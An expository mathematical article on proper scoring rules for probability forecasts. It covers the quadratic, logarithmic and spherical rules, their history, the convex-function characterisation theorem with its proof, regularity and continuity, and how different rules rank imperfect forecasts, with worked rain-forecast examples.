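# Proper scoring rules: how they order probability forecasts, what the logarithmic score measures, and how forecasts are combined

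## What is a proper scoring rule?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome of an event, and the formula computes a score from those probabilities and the outcome that happens. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. Meteorologists use proper scoring rules to check weather forecasts, economists use them to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. Public forecasting sites use them too. Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

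### Expected scores and propriety

Suppose an event has n possible outcomes, of which exactly one will occur. A probability forecast q is a list of n nonnegative numbers q(1), …, q(n) that add up to one. For example, a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is the forecast (0.7, 0.3) over the outcomes "rain" and "dry". A scoring rule is a function s(q, j) that gives forecast q a number when outcome j occurs. Authors differ on whether that number is a reward or a penalty, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that most of the recent literature treats it as a penalty. The formulas below treat it as a reward, so higher is better. Results from papers that use penalties appear with their signs reversed.

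Forecasters have to settle on a report before they know the outcome, so they cannot choose it by the score it will get. They can choose it by the score it will get on average. If outcomes follow a distribution p, the expected score of report q is

S(q; p) = Σ p(j) s(q, j),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes j. Here p may be what the forecaster believes, or it may be the actual chances, whether or not anyone knows them. The arithmetic is the same. A rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every p and every q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p.

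Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. One such rule gives a forecaster one point if the outcome they rated most likely occurs, and zero otherwise. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.7 points from reporting 70%, and no other report does better. But they would also expect 0.7 points from reporting 51% or 99%, so the rule gives them no reason to report 70% instead. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is also proper but not strictly proper.

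Propriety also assumes that forecasters want a high expected score, but a prize can give them a different goal. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, describes the football prediction tournaments that the University of York's mathematics department runs for its members. If only the winner gets a prize, a player in second or third place near the end has reason to report bolder probabilities than they believe, since a safe forecast will not close the gap. While leading one tournament with a few games to go, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities than those already calculated, then noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the runner-up had been submitting all along. A reward that rises in proportion to the score avoids the problem, but a bonus for passing a threshold does not.

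### The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules

Three strictly proper rules turn up throughout the literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define them as follows, with k running over all the outcomes:

- Quadratic rule, or Brier score: s(q, j) = 2q(j) − Σ q(k)² − 1
- Logarithmic rule: s(q, j) = ln q(j)
- Spherical rule: s(q, j) = q(j) / √(Σ q(k)²)

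The quadratic score is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is a list with 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and one who was certain and wrong scores −2. MacKay halves the score, and for events with two outcomes many authors keep only one of the two squared terms, which also halves the score because the terms are equal. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the order of the expected scores.

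The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its maximum is also 0, but it has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gave that outcome zero probability scores minus infinity.

The spherical rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to psychology in the 1960s, divides the forecast q by its length as a vector. The scores for the outcomes therefore form a vector of length one, which is a point on a sphere. The expected score under p is the length of p times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is greatest when q points in the same direction as p, which happens only when q equals p, because the probabilities in each add up to one.

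### A forecaster who believes 70%

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and is considering whether to report 60%, 70% or 90%. The table shows the score for each report if it rains and if it does not, and the expected score based on the forecaster's 70% belief.

| Report | Quadratic: rain | Quadratic: dry | Quadratic: expected | Logarithmic: rain | Logarithmic: dry | Logarithmic: expected |
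|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.32 | −0.72 | −0.44 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.632 |
| 70% | −0.18 | −0.98 | −0.42 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.02 | −1.62 | −0.50 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

If it rains, a report of 90% scores higher than the honest report of 70%, and if it stays dry, a report of 60% scores higher. But 70% has the highest expected score of the three. Moving away from it raises the score in one kind of weather and lowers it in the other, and the loss is larger than the gain when each is weighted by the forecaster's probability for that weather. The honest report also has a higher expected score than any other report. With two outcomes, a belief p in rain and a report q, the slope of the expected quadratic score is 4(p − q), so the expected score rises until q reaches p and then falls. The slope of the expected logarithmic score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which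 is also zero only at q = p.

The linear rule, s(q, j) = q(j), is simpler but not proper. It scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. If our forecaster reports q, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. That comes to 0.54 for a report of 60%, 0.58 for the honest 70% and 0.66 for 90%, and it is highest, at 0.70, for a report of 100%. Anyone who thinks one of the two outcomes is more likely therefore expects the best score from claiming to be certain of it. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear rule also fails for continuous quantities. A forecaster whose belief is a standard bell curve expects a higher score from reporting a probability spread evenly over a narrow interval around its centre than from reporting the curve itself.

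### History

Proper scoring rules grew out of worries about this sort of gaming. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters were liable to end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. His remedy was the quadratic score, which he counted as a penalty from 0 to 2. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, credits Good with proving it strictly proper and finds Brier's own argument hard to follow. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in its modern form in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would report his actual probabilities and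 carry out the experiments his client would want. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper described the whole family of proper rules for finite lists of outcomes and made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery, in the 2007 version of their report, extended the description to outcomes of any kind. They trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

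### Expected score, entropy and divergence

The theory mainly uses two quantities derived from a scoring rule. The first is the expected score function G(p) = S(p; p), which is the score that forecasters expect when they believe p and report p. Setting q = p in the formulas gives G(p) = Σ p(j)² − 1 for the quadratic rule and G(p) = Σ p(j) ln p(j) for the logarithmic rule. For the forecaster who believes 70%, G is 0.49 + 0.09 − 1 = −0.42 under the quadratic rule and −0.611 under the logarithmic rule, which are the expected scores in the middle row of the table. For a strictly proper rule, G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The characterisation of proper rules depends on this fact.

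Minus G is the generalised entropy, which measures the uncertainty in p under the rule. At 70% it is 0.42 for the quadratic rule and 0.611 for the logarithmic rule. Under both rules it is zero when the forecast is certain. With two outcomes it is highest at even odds, where it reaches 0.5 for the quadratic rule and 0.693 for the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic version is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Sign conventions vary in the literature, and Gneiting and Raftery call G itself the "generalized entropy".

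The other quantity is the divergence, the expected loss from reporting q when p is true:

D(p, q) = S(p; p) − S(q; p).

For the quadratic rule the terms collect into Σ (p(j) − q(j))², the squared distance between the two lists. For the logarithmic rule they give Σ p(j) ln(p(j)/q(j)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. If the true chance of rain is 70% and the report is 90%, the quadratic divergence is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the logarithmic one is 0.154. Now swap the two, so that the truth is 90% and the report 70%. The quadratic divergence is still 0.08, but the logarithmic one drops to 0.116. A divergence need not be the same in both directions, which is why it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. (The order of writing varies too: Gneiting and Raftery put the forecast first and the truth second.)

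### What a scoring rule can rank

Scores are numbers, so a scoring rule ranks whatever it scores from best to worst, with ties allowed. But people apply scoring rules to reports, probability distributions and forecasters, and the resulting rankings mean different things.

With the truth p held fixed, a scoring rule ranks each report q by its expected score S(q; p). Since S(q; p) = G(p) − D(p, q) and G(p) is the same for every report, reports with a smaller divergence D(p, q) from the truth rank higher. If the true chance of rain is 70%, both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule rank a report of 70% first, 60% second and 90% last. Every strictly proper rule ranks the truth first, but two such rules can disagree about the order of the other reports.

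Distributions can be ranked by how informative they are by comparing their values of G(p). This ranking involves no separate true distribution, because each distribution gets the score that someone who believed it would expect. A 90% chance of rain comes first, with a quadratic G of −0.18, followed by 70% at −0.42 and 50% at −0.5. The logarithmic values, −0.325, −0.611 and −0.693, give the same order. The 90% forecast comes last in the ranking of reports about a 70% chance because that ranking compares how well each report is expected to score when the chance is 70%, rather than how informative each forecast would be if believed.

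Forecasters can be ranked by averaging the scores they actually received over a series of events. Brier works through an example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. With the sign of his score reversed so that higher is better, the forecaster averaged −0.19. Someone who said 30% every time would have averaged −0.42, because they would have matched the frequency of rain exactly but never distinguished one occasion from another. Someone who said 20% every time would have averaged −0.44.

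A record of this kind depends partly on luck, since on any one wet day a forecaster who said 90% outscores one who said 70%, whatever the real chance was. It also depends on the events. A forecaster who always reports the local frequency of rain can expect a quadratic score of −0.5 where it rains on half of all days and −0.18 where it rains on one day in ten, with no difference in skill. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies. Meteorologists often try to correct for this with a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a proper scoring rule.

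The choice of scoring rule can change which of two players scores higher, even on a single event. In one of MacKay's examples, Brazil beats Ghana in an imaginary match. The first player had given probabilities of 50% for a Brazil win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss, and the second had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The quadratic rule scores the first player higher, at −0.38 against −0.405 on the scale used above, because the second put so much probability on the draw. The spherical rule also favors the first player, at 0.811 against 0.774. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probabilities given to a Brazil win, so it scores the second player higher, at −0.60 against −0.69.

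In the long run, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will beat any rival under every strictly proper rule. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They consider this unavoidable and advise choosing the rule to suit the application.

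## Which scoring rules are proper, and what makes a rule regular?

Every strictly convex function on the set of forecasts yields at least one strictly proper scoring rule, so there are many rules to choose from for a given application. Conversely, every regular strictly proper rule comes from such a function. The function is the expected score function G(p) = S(p; p), and the scores are heights on the planes that touch its graph from below.

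### The theorem

Write e_j for the forecast that is certain of outcome j. A list g(q) of n numbers is a subgradient of G at q if

G(p) ≥ G(q) + ⟨g(q), p − q⟩ for every forecast p,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". As p varies, the right-hand side traces out a flat plane that meets the graph of G at q and never rises above it. Where G is differentiable there is only one such plane, the tangent plane, and g(q) is the ordinary gradient. Where G has a crease, several planes fit.

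The theorem is that a regular rule is proper exactly when it has the form

s(q, j) = G(q) + ⟨g(q), e_j − q⟩

for some convex function G with subgradient g, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. "Regular" is a condition on infinite scores, explained below. A rule whose scores are all finite meets it automatically.

With two outcomes, the theorem is easy to draw. Let x be the probability of rain. The quadratic rule has G(x) = −2x(1 − x), whose graph is a shallow bowl that falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at x = 1. A report of 70% corresponds to the tangent line at x = 0.7, where the height is −0.42 and the slope is 0.8. The line's height is −0.18 at x = 1, which is the score if it rains, and −0.98 at x = 0, which is the score if it stays dry. At any x between 0 and 1, its height is the expected score of the 70% report when the true chance of rain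 is x.

A report of 90% gives a different line, which has a height of −0.50 at x = 0.7. The line is 0.08 below the bowl there, and this gap is the divergence between a true chance of 70% and a report of 90%. Every line stays below the bowl except where it touches, so for a forecaster who believes 70%, no line is higher at x = 0.7 than the one that touches there. With three outcomes, the forecasts fill a triangle, the bowl sits over it, and the scores are the heights of the touching plane at the three corners.

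This also gives a recipe for making new rules. For a yes/no event the formula becomes

s(x, rain) = G(x) + (1 − x)G′(x) and s(x, dry) = G(x) − xG′(x),

where G′ is the slope of G. Take G(x) = −√(x(1 − x)), a function that Gneiting and Raftery mention for its connection with boosting, a technique in machine learning. The recipe gives a score of −½√((1 − x)/x) for rain and −½√(x/(1 − x)) for dry weather. A forecaster who believes and reports 70% would score −0.327 or −0.764, and would expect −0.458. The rule is strictly proper because G is strictly convex, so there is no need to check every possible misreport.

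The slope of a convex function never falls, so the score for rain never falls as x rises. With any number of outcomes, the best possible score when j happens is G(e_j), which a forecaster gets by forecasting j with certainty. *The Characterization of Strictly Proper Scoring Rules in Decision Making* (Haim, 1981) derives this directly from the definition of propriety.

A scoring rule can be improper even when S(p; p) is convex. Under the improper linear rule, S(p; p) = Σ p(j)², which is strictly convex, but the scores do not lie on a plane that touches its graph without crossing it. The line for a report of 100%, for example, crosses the graph. Putting G(q) = Σ q(j)² into the formula gives 2q(j) − Σ q(k)² instead, which is the quadratic rule with 1 added to every score.

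### The proof

Suppose first that a rule has the form in the theorem. Weighting the scores by p(j) and adding them up gives the expected score of report q when outcomes follow p:

S(q; p) = G(q) + ⟨g(q), p − q⟩.

If the forecaster reports honestly, q = p and the last term is zero, so S(p; p) = G(p). For any other report, the subgradient inequality implies that the right-hand side is at most G(p). So S(q; p) ≤ S(p; p), and the rule is proper.

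Now suppose that G is strictly convex and that some other report q did as well as the honest report p. The plane that touches G at q would also touch it at p, so the straight line joining G's heights at q and p would lie in that plane. Between q and p, the graph of G cannot go below the plane, and because G is convex, it cannot go above the line. G would therefore be straight between q and p, which is impossible for a strictly convex function.

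For the other direction, start with a regular proper rule and define G(p) as S(p; p). Take two forecasts p and r and a mixture of them, m = λp + (1 − λ)r, with λ between 0 and 1. With the report fixed, the expected score under the mixture is the same mixture of the expected scores under p and r, so

G(m) = S(m; m) = λS(m; p) + (1 − λ)S(m; r) ≤ λG(p) + (1 − λ)G(r).

The inequality holds because someone who believes p cannot do better than report p, and likewise for r. So G is convex. If the rule is strictly proper and p and r differ, the inequality is strict, and G is strictly convex.

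We still need a subgradient, and the list of scores g(q) = (s(q, 1), …, s(q, n)) is one. With this choice, ⟨g(q), p⟩ = S(q; p) and ⟨g(q), q⟩ = G(q). The subgradient inequality then reduces to G(p) ≥ S(q; p), which is the definition of propriety, and the formula in the theorem reduces to the identity s(q, j) = s(q, j). Haim gives essentially this proof for rules with finite scores, but rules with infinite scores require more care.

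### Who proved what

McCarthy announced the result in 1956 without proofs. According to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021), McCarthy asserted that any convex function of the probabilities would work and added only that the derivative had to be taken "in a suitable generalized sense".

McCarthy's version extends G from probabilities to all lists z of nonnegative numbers, so that doubling every entry of z doubles G. The score for outcome j is then the slope of G as entry j increases. For the logarithmic rule, the extended function is Σ z(j) ln(z(j)/Σ z(k)), and its slope at a forecast q is ln q(j), which is the logarithmic score. Without the extension, the slope of Σ q(j) ln q(j) is ln q(j) + 1. Jacob Marschak pointed out this mismatch in 1959, and Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler answered it in 1971 with the extended function. They also supplied the proof that McCarthy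 had omitted, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit them with extending the theorem to probability densities on the real line.

Savage's paper, also from 1971, proved the version with touching planes, but only for rules with finite scores. Waggoner notes that Savage excluded the logarithmic rule on purpose. Savage called one of his formulas "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery set out to make it rigorous. Their theorem also uses touching planes, but it allows scores of minus infinity.

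### Why regularity is needed

A scoring rule is regular if every expected score S(q; p) is finite, except that it may be minus infinity when q differs from p. For a finite list of outcomes, this means that s(q, j) must be finite when q(j) is above zero, but may also be minus infinity when q(j) is zero. Gneiting and Raftery require regularity because it allows the logarithmic rule, which can give a score of minus infinity, but restricts infinite scores that would otherwise make expected scores unusable.

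By convention, zero times minus infinity is zero in these sums. Someone who is certain of rain and says so expects a logarithmic score of 0, because the score of minus infinity for dry weather is multiplied by a probability of zero. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance of rain but reports 100% expects a score of minus infinity.

A score of plus infinity would be far more damaging. If a report earned plus infinity when it rained and a finite score when it stayed dry, everyone who gave rain any chance would expect plus infinity from that report. If it instead earned minus infinity in dry weather, its expected score would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Waggoner gives both reasons for ruling out plus infinity.

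A score of minus infinity is harmless only for outcomes that the report had ruled out. Suppose a 70% forecast of rain scored minus infinity in dry weather. A forecaster who believed 70% would then have an expected score of minus infinity for reporting it honestly, and the rule could be proper only if every other report also gave them an expected score of minus infinity. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the proper rules for yes/no events that are not regular are those where every report strictly between 0 and 1 has plus infinity as one of its two scores, or every such report has minus infinity as one of them. They call these rules uninteresting, and none of them is strictly proper.

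### Vertical planes and Waggoner's theorem

The first half of the proof assumed that G has a subgradient at every forecast. A convex function always has one where every outcome has positive probability, but it may not have one on the boundary, where some outcome has probability zero. For the logarithmic rule and a yes/no event, G(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which gets steeper without limit as x approaches 1, so its only tangent there is vertical. The yes/no case is easy to handle by allowing infinite slopes at 0 and 1, as Gneiting and Raftery do. With more outcomes, it is less clear how to define a vertical plane, since it may be vertical in some directions and not in others.

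Waggoner answers this by extending linear functions to allow infinite values. An ordinary linear function f satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Waggoner keeps the first condition and requires the second only when f(x) + f(y) is not infinity minus infinity. A function that meets these conditions either is an ordinary linear function or equals plus infinity on one side of a flat surface through the origin and minus infinity on the other. On the surface itself, which has one dimension fewer, f is again one of these two types.

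A forecast of 60% rain, 40% snow and no chance of dry weather lies on one edge of the triangle of forecasts. A touching plane there can be vertical in directions that lead into the triangle and have a finite slope along the edge. In that case, the scores for rain and snow are finite and the score for dry weather is minus infinity, as they are under the logarithmic rule. At the corner where rain is certain, the plane can be vertical towards both snow and dry weather.

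Waggoner uses these functions in place of ordinary subgradients to prove a fuller theorem for finite lists of outcomes. Every convex function that is finite on the whole set of forecasts has at least one touching plane at each forecast. Any choice of one plane per forecast gives a regular proper rule, which is strictly proper if the function is strictly convex. Conversely, every regular proper rule comes from a convex function, and that function must be strictly convex if the rule is strictly proper.

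The scores meet the conditions for regularity. A touching plane never rises above G, and G is finite at the corners, so no score can be plus infinity. The average of the scores, weighted by the reported probabilities q(j), is G(q), which is also finite. So no outcome with positive reported probability can have a score of minus infinity.

Savage's theorem describes the form of every finite proper rule but doesn't settle which convex functions have such a rule. Some have none, because at some boundary point every plane that touches them is vertical. Gneiting and Raftery had stated informally that any bounded convex function generates a proper rule. Waggoner knew of no formal proofs but thinks experts probably knew the facts for the full set of forecasts.

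A convex function does not always yield a regular proper rule when forecasters may use only some of the possible forecasts. Suppose a questionnaire accepts probabilities of rain from 10% to 90%, and its designer rescales the G of the logarithmic rule to fit that range. The touching line at 90% is then vertical, so the formula gives plus infinity for rain and minus infinity for dry weather. A forecaster who reports 90% still thinks dry weather possible, so the expected score is undefined. Waggoner proves that on a restricted set of reports, a convex function yields a regular proper rule exactly when every allowed report has a touching plane whose value is not plus infinity at any corner.

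### Continuity in the truth and at the boundary

Whether a small change makes only a small difference to the expected score depends on whether the change is in the forecast or in the true chances.

For a fixed report q, S(q; p) is the average of the outcomes' scores, weighted by the true chances p(j). It is therefore linear in p, and continuous, wherever it is finite. It can jump only if some outcome's score is minus infinity. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, a report of 100% rain has an expected score of 0 if rain is certain and minus infinity if there is any chance of dry weather.

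In G(p) = S(p; p), p is both the forecast and the true distribution, so changing p changes both. Gneiting and Raftery cite a standard result from R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* that a convex function of this kind is continuous except possibly at the boundary. It can jump upwards there, so a forecast that gives some outcome zero probability can have a higher G than the forecasts next to it.

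To see what such a jump requires, take the quadratic rule for a yes/no event and add a bonus of 0.1 to G at exactly x = 0 and x = 1. The new function is still strictly convex. Suppose a forecaster who claims certainty scores 0.1 if right and −100 if wrong. Someone who is 99.95% sure of rain would expect 0.9995 × 0.1 − 0.0005 × 100 ≈ 0.05 from claiming certainty, but about −0.001 from reporting 99.95%. Anyone more than about 99.9% sure would expect to gain by rounding up to 100%.

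A harsher finite penalty would move this threshold closer to 100% but not remove it, because as a belief approaches certainty, the expected loss from the penalty approaches zero while the bonus keeps almost all of its value. So a rule with this G has to give minus infinity to a forecaster who was certain and wrong. In the picture, the bonus lifts the end of the bowl to a separate point above the rim. Any line through that point with a finite slope passes above part of the bowl just beside it, so only a vertical line avoids this.

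It follows that a proper rule with only finite scores has a G that is continuous everywhere, including the boundary. The converse fails for the logarithmic rule, whose G is also continuous everywhere even though some of its scores are minus infinity.

Waggoner describes a rule that consists only of such bonuses. A forecast that rules out k outcomes scores k if one of the remaining outcomes occurs, and minus infinity otherwise. If the possible outcomes are rain, snow and dry weather, a forecaster who rules out snow gets one point if it doesn't snow. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the score doesn't depend on the probabilities given to the remaining outcomes. Adding the quadratic score makes it strictly proper.

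### Continuity in the report, and a kink at even odds

For a fixed truth, the score depends on the height and slope of G at the report. The height is continuous in the interior of the set of forecasts, so any jump in the score there must come from the slope. Where a convex function is differentiable, it has a single slope, and the slopes at nearby points converge to it. At a kink, the slopes approach different values from different sides, and no choice of slope at the kink can match them all. The score is therefore continuous in the report at exactly those interior points where G is differentiable.

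A yes/no event with G(x) = x² + |x − ½| shows what happens at a kink. The slope is 2x − 1 when x is below ½ and 2x + 1 when x is above it. The formula then gives these scores:

- Report below ½: 2x − x² − ½ for rain, ½ − x² for dry weather
- Report above ½: 2x − x² + ½ for rain, −½ − x² for dry weather

Raising the report past ½ adds one point to the score if it rains and subtracts one point if it stays dry. The next table gives the scores for several reports and the expected score when the true chance of rain is 70%.

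| Report | Score if rain | Score if dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.140 | 0.340 | 0.200 |
| 49% | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| 51% | 1.260 | −0.760 | 0.654 |
| 70% | 1.410 | −0.990 | 0.690 |
| 90% | 1.490 | −1.310 | 0.650 |

As the report increases past ½, the expected score jumps from 0.25 to 0.65. It then rises to its maximum of 0.69 at the honest report of 70% and falls again. The rule is strictly proper despite the jump, because x² makes G strictly convex on both sides of the kink and the slope of G increases at the kink.

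The jump comes from the |x − ½| part of G, which acts as a side bet in which the forecaster wins half a point if the outcome they called more likely occurs and loses half a point if it doesn't. Moving the report from 49% to 51% switches the bet from dry weather to rain. If the true chance of rain is p, the switch changes the expected score by 2p − 1, which is 0.4 when p is 0.7 and zero when p is ½. A forecaster whose belief is near ½ therefore expects to gain or lose little by reporting on the wrong side of it.

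At exactly ½, any slope from 0 to 2 gives a line that touches the graph. A slope of 0 gives a score of 0.25 whether or not it rains, and a slope of 1 gives 0.75 for rain and −0.25 for dry weather. Each slope defines a different strictly proper rule with the same G. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that if G is differentiable everywhere, it determines the rule completely. The range of slopes at ½ matters when several forecasts are combined into one.

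Continuity is also a condition in theorems about incoherent forecasts, which break the laws of probability. The definition of continuity in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (2021) allows infinite values, so it covers the logarithmic rule, whose score for an outcome falls steadily toward minus infinity as the probability given to that outcome approaches zero.

Kinks can also arise from practical decisions. Haim considers someone who uses a forecast to choose between several actions, such as carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home. Each action has a utility for each outcome, and the user takes the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast. If G is this highest expected utility, the theorem's formula gives the forecaster a score equal to the utility the user ends up with. The graph of G is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the best action changes. The rule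 is proper but not strictly proper, because the forecaster gets the same score for reporting a 70% or an 80% chance of rain if the user would carry an umbrella either way.

To make the rule strictly proper, Haim replaces G with its exponential, which curves the flat pieces, and uses the slope on one side of each kink. This works with two outcomes if the utility of each action the user might take depends on which outcome occurs. Haim claims that it works for any number of outcomes, but the proof contains a mistake. With three or more outcomes, different forecasts can lead to the same action with the same expected utility. Haim's formula depends on the forecast only through the chosen action and its expected utility, so these forecasts get identical scores whichever outcome occurs, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

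## How does a strictly proper rule put all forecasts in order?

For a fixed truth p, the expected scores S(q; p) order all reports q completely, because any two scores can be compared. A regular rule may give some reports an expected score of minus infinity, and those reports tie for last place. Under the logarithmic rule, this happens to every report that assigns zero probability to an outcome that could happen, however accurate the report is otherwise.

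A strictly proper rule ranks p alone at the top, but many other forecasts tie below it. If the true chance of rain is 70%, reports of 60% and 80% tie under the quadratic rule. With three outcomes, the reports that tie near p form a closed curve around it in the triangle of forecasts. These curves are circles under the quadratic rule and usually stretched ovals under the spherical and logarithmic rules, so which errors count as equally bad depends on the rule.

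### Moving a report straight towards the truth

Under every strictly proper rule, the true probabilities get the highest expected score, and moving a report in a straight line towards them always raises its expected score.

To prove this, start with a report q that differs from p and move it a fraction t of the way to p. The new report is r = (1 − t)q + tp. If t is 1, then r is p itself, and the claim is just strict propriety. Otherwise, consider a forecaster who believes r. With the report fixed, the expected score is linear in the truth, so

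S(r; r) = tS(r; p) + (1 − t)S(r; q),

S(q; r) = tS(q; p) + (1 − t)S(q; q).

Strict propriety makes the first line larger than the second. Rearranging gives

t[S(r; p) − S(q; p)] > (1 − t)[S(q; q) − S(r; q)].

The right-hand side is positive, because someone who believes q expects the best score from reporting q. So S(r; p) is greater than S(q; p). This also holds if S(q; p) is minus infinity, because r gives some probability to everything that could happen, so its expected score is finite.

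Fissler and Ziegel (2019) give a more general form of this argument in *Order-sensitivity and equivariance of scoring functions* and credit it to Nau's *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?* (1985). The argument does not require G to be smooth, so it covers rules with kinks, like the one in the previous section. The expected score can jump at a kink, but only upward as the forecast moves toward the truth.

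It follows that a small step straight towards p improves the expected score of any other report, so the expected score has no local peak except at p. For yes/no events, it also follows that every strictly proper rule gives the same order to reports on the same side of the true probability. If the chance of rain is 10%, a report of 19% ranks above 30%, and 30% ranks above 50%.

Strictly proper rules all agree on the order of q and r only when one of them lies on the straight line between the other and p. Suppose r does not lie between q and p. With three outcomes, we can draw a line across the triangle with r on one side and both q and p on the other. We then offer a bet that has a positive expected value for beliefs on one side of the line and a negative one for beliefs on the other. Each forecaster takes the bet or its reverse, whichever their report favours. Since p and q are on the same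 side, a forecaster who reports q gets the side of the bet that is favourable under p, and one who reports r gets the unfavourable side. Adding this bet to the quadratic rule with a large enough stake gives a strictly proper rule that ranks q above r. If q does not lie between r and p either, a different bet gives a strictly proper rule that ranks r above q.

For yes/no events, bets of this kind are the building blocks of all regular proper rules. Each has a threshold c, and the forecaster's side depends on whether the report is above or below c. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that the blocks rank reports on the same side of the truth correctly, allowing ties, and that every weighted mixture of them does so too. Where G is smooth, the weight on threshold c is its second derivative G″(c), and the divergence is

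D(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| G″(c) dc,

where the integral covers the thresholds between p and q. Only those thresholds matter, because at any other threshold the report puts the forecaster on the same side of the bet as the truth would.

### Reports on opposite sides of the truth

Suppose the true chance of rain is 10%, and two forecasts give it as 2% and 19%. Their squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.0081. The quadratic divergence counts each squared error twice, once for rain and once for dry weather.

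| Report | Quadratic divergence | Spherical divergence | Logarithmic divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0128 | 0.0037 | 0.084 |
| 19% | 0.0162 | 0.0065 | 0.031 |

The quadratic and spherical rules rank a forecast of 2% above one of 19%, while the logarithmic rule ranks 19% above 2% by a wide margin. Compared with an honest forecast of 10%, a forecast of 2% gains 0.085 in logarithmic score on each dry day and loses 1.609 on each wet one. Dry days are nine times as common, but their gains don't make up for the losses on wet days.

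The difference comes from the weights G″(c). For the quadratic rule the weight is 4 at every threshold, so only the size of the error matters. For the logarithmic rule it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 51 at 2%, 11 at 10% and 6.5 at 19%. An error towards zero therefore covers thresholds with much larger weights than an equal error towards 50%.

Machete (2012, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*) proves a general version for yes/no events. Take two reports that are equally far from the truth, one nearer to even odds and one more extreme. The quadratic rule ties them, the logarithmic rule ranks the one nearer to even odds higher, and the spherical rule ranks the more extreme one higher. Machete also shows that the logarithmic rule ties the report nearer to even odds with an extreme report that is closer to the truth. In the example above, 19% ties with about 4.2%, so the logarithmic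 rule ranks every report between 1% and 4.2% below 19%, even though each is closer to the truth.

With three or more outcomes, rules can rank reports differently even when the reports make the same error on one outcome. Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, imagines Sherlock Holmes giving three suspects probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, then learning something that raises the first to 1/2. The other two probabilities must fall by a total of 1/6. Holmes could reduce them in proportion, which gives (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), or by equal amounts, which gives (1/2, 5/12, 1/12).

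Lukits uses these three distributions to study how people should revise their beliefs, but they can also serve as a truth and two reports. If the original probabilities are the truth, the quadratic divergence is 0.045 for the proportional report and 0.042 for the equal one. The logarithmic divergences are 0.057 and 0.072, so the two rules rank the reports in opposite orders. Among all reports that give the first suspect a probability of 1/2, the proportional report is best under the logarithmic rule and the equal one is best under the quadratic rule.

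For continuous quantities, the answer depends on which errors we regard as equal in size. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts that have the right shape but are too wide or too narrow by the same factor. One rule it covers, the continuous ranked probability score, treats "the quantity will be at most x" as a yes/no event for every threshold x and adds up the squared errors, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

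Suppose the truth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasts are bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 2 and ½. The logarithmic divergence is 0.318 for the wide forecast and 0.807 for the narrow one, so the wide forecast ranks higher. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the divergences are 0.092 and 0.046, so the narrow forecast ranks higher.

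The second result follows from a change of units. The divergence of the continuous ranked probability score is symmetric, so it penalizes reporting a width of 2 when the truth is 1 as much as reporting 1 when the truth is 2. The latter is the same mistake as reporting ½ when the truth is 1, with all lengths doubled. Because this divergence grows in proportion to length, it is exactly twice as large for the wide forecast as for the narrow one, whatever the shape of the distribution. The quadratic divergence between probability densities is also symmetric, but it shrinks as lengths grow, so the quadratic rule ranks the wide forecast higher. The spherical rule ranks the two equally.

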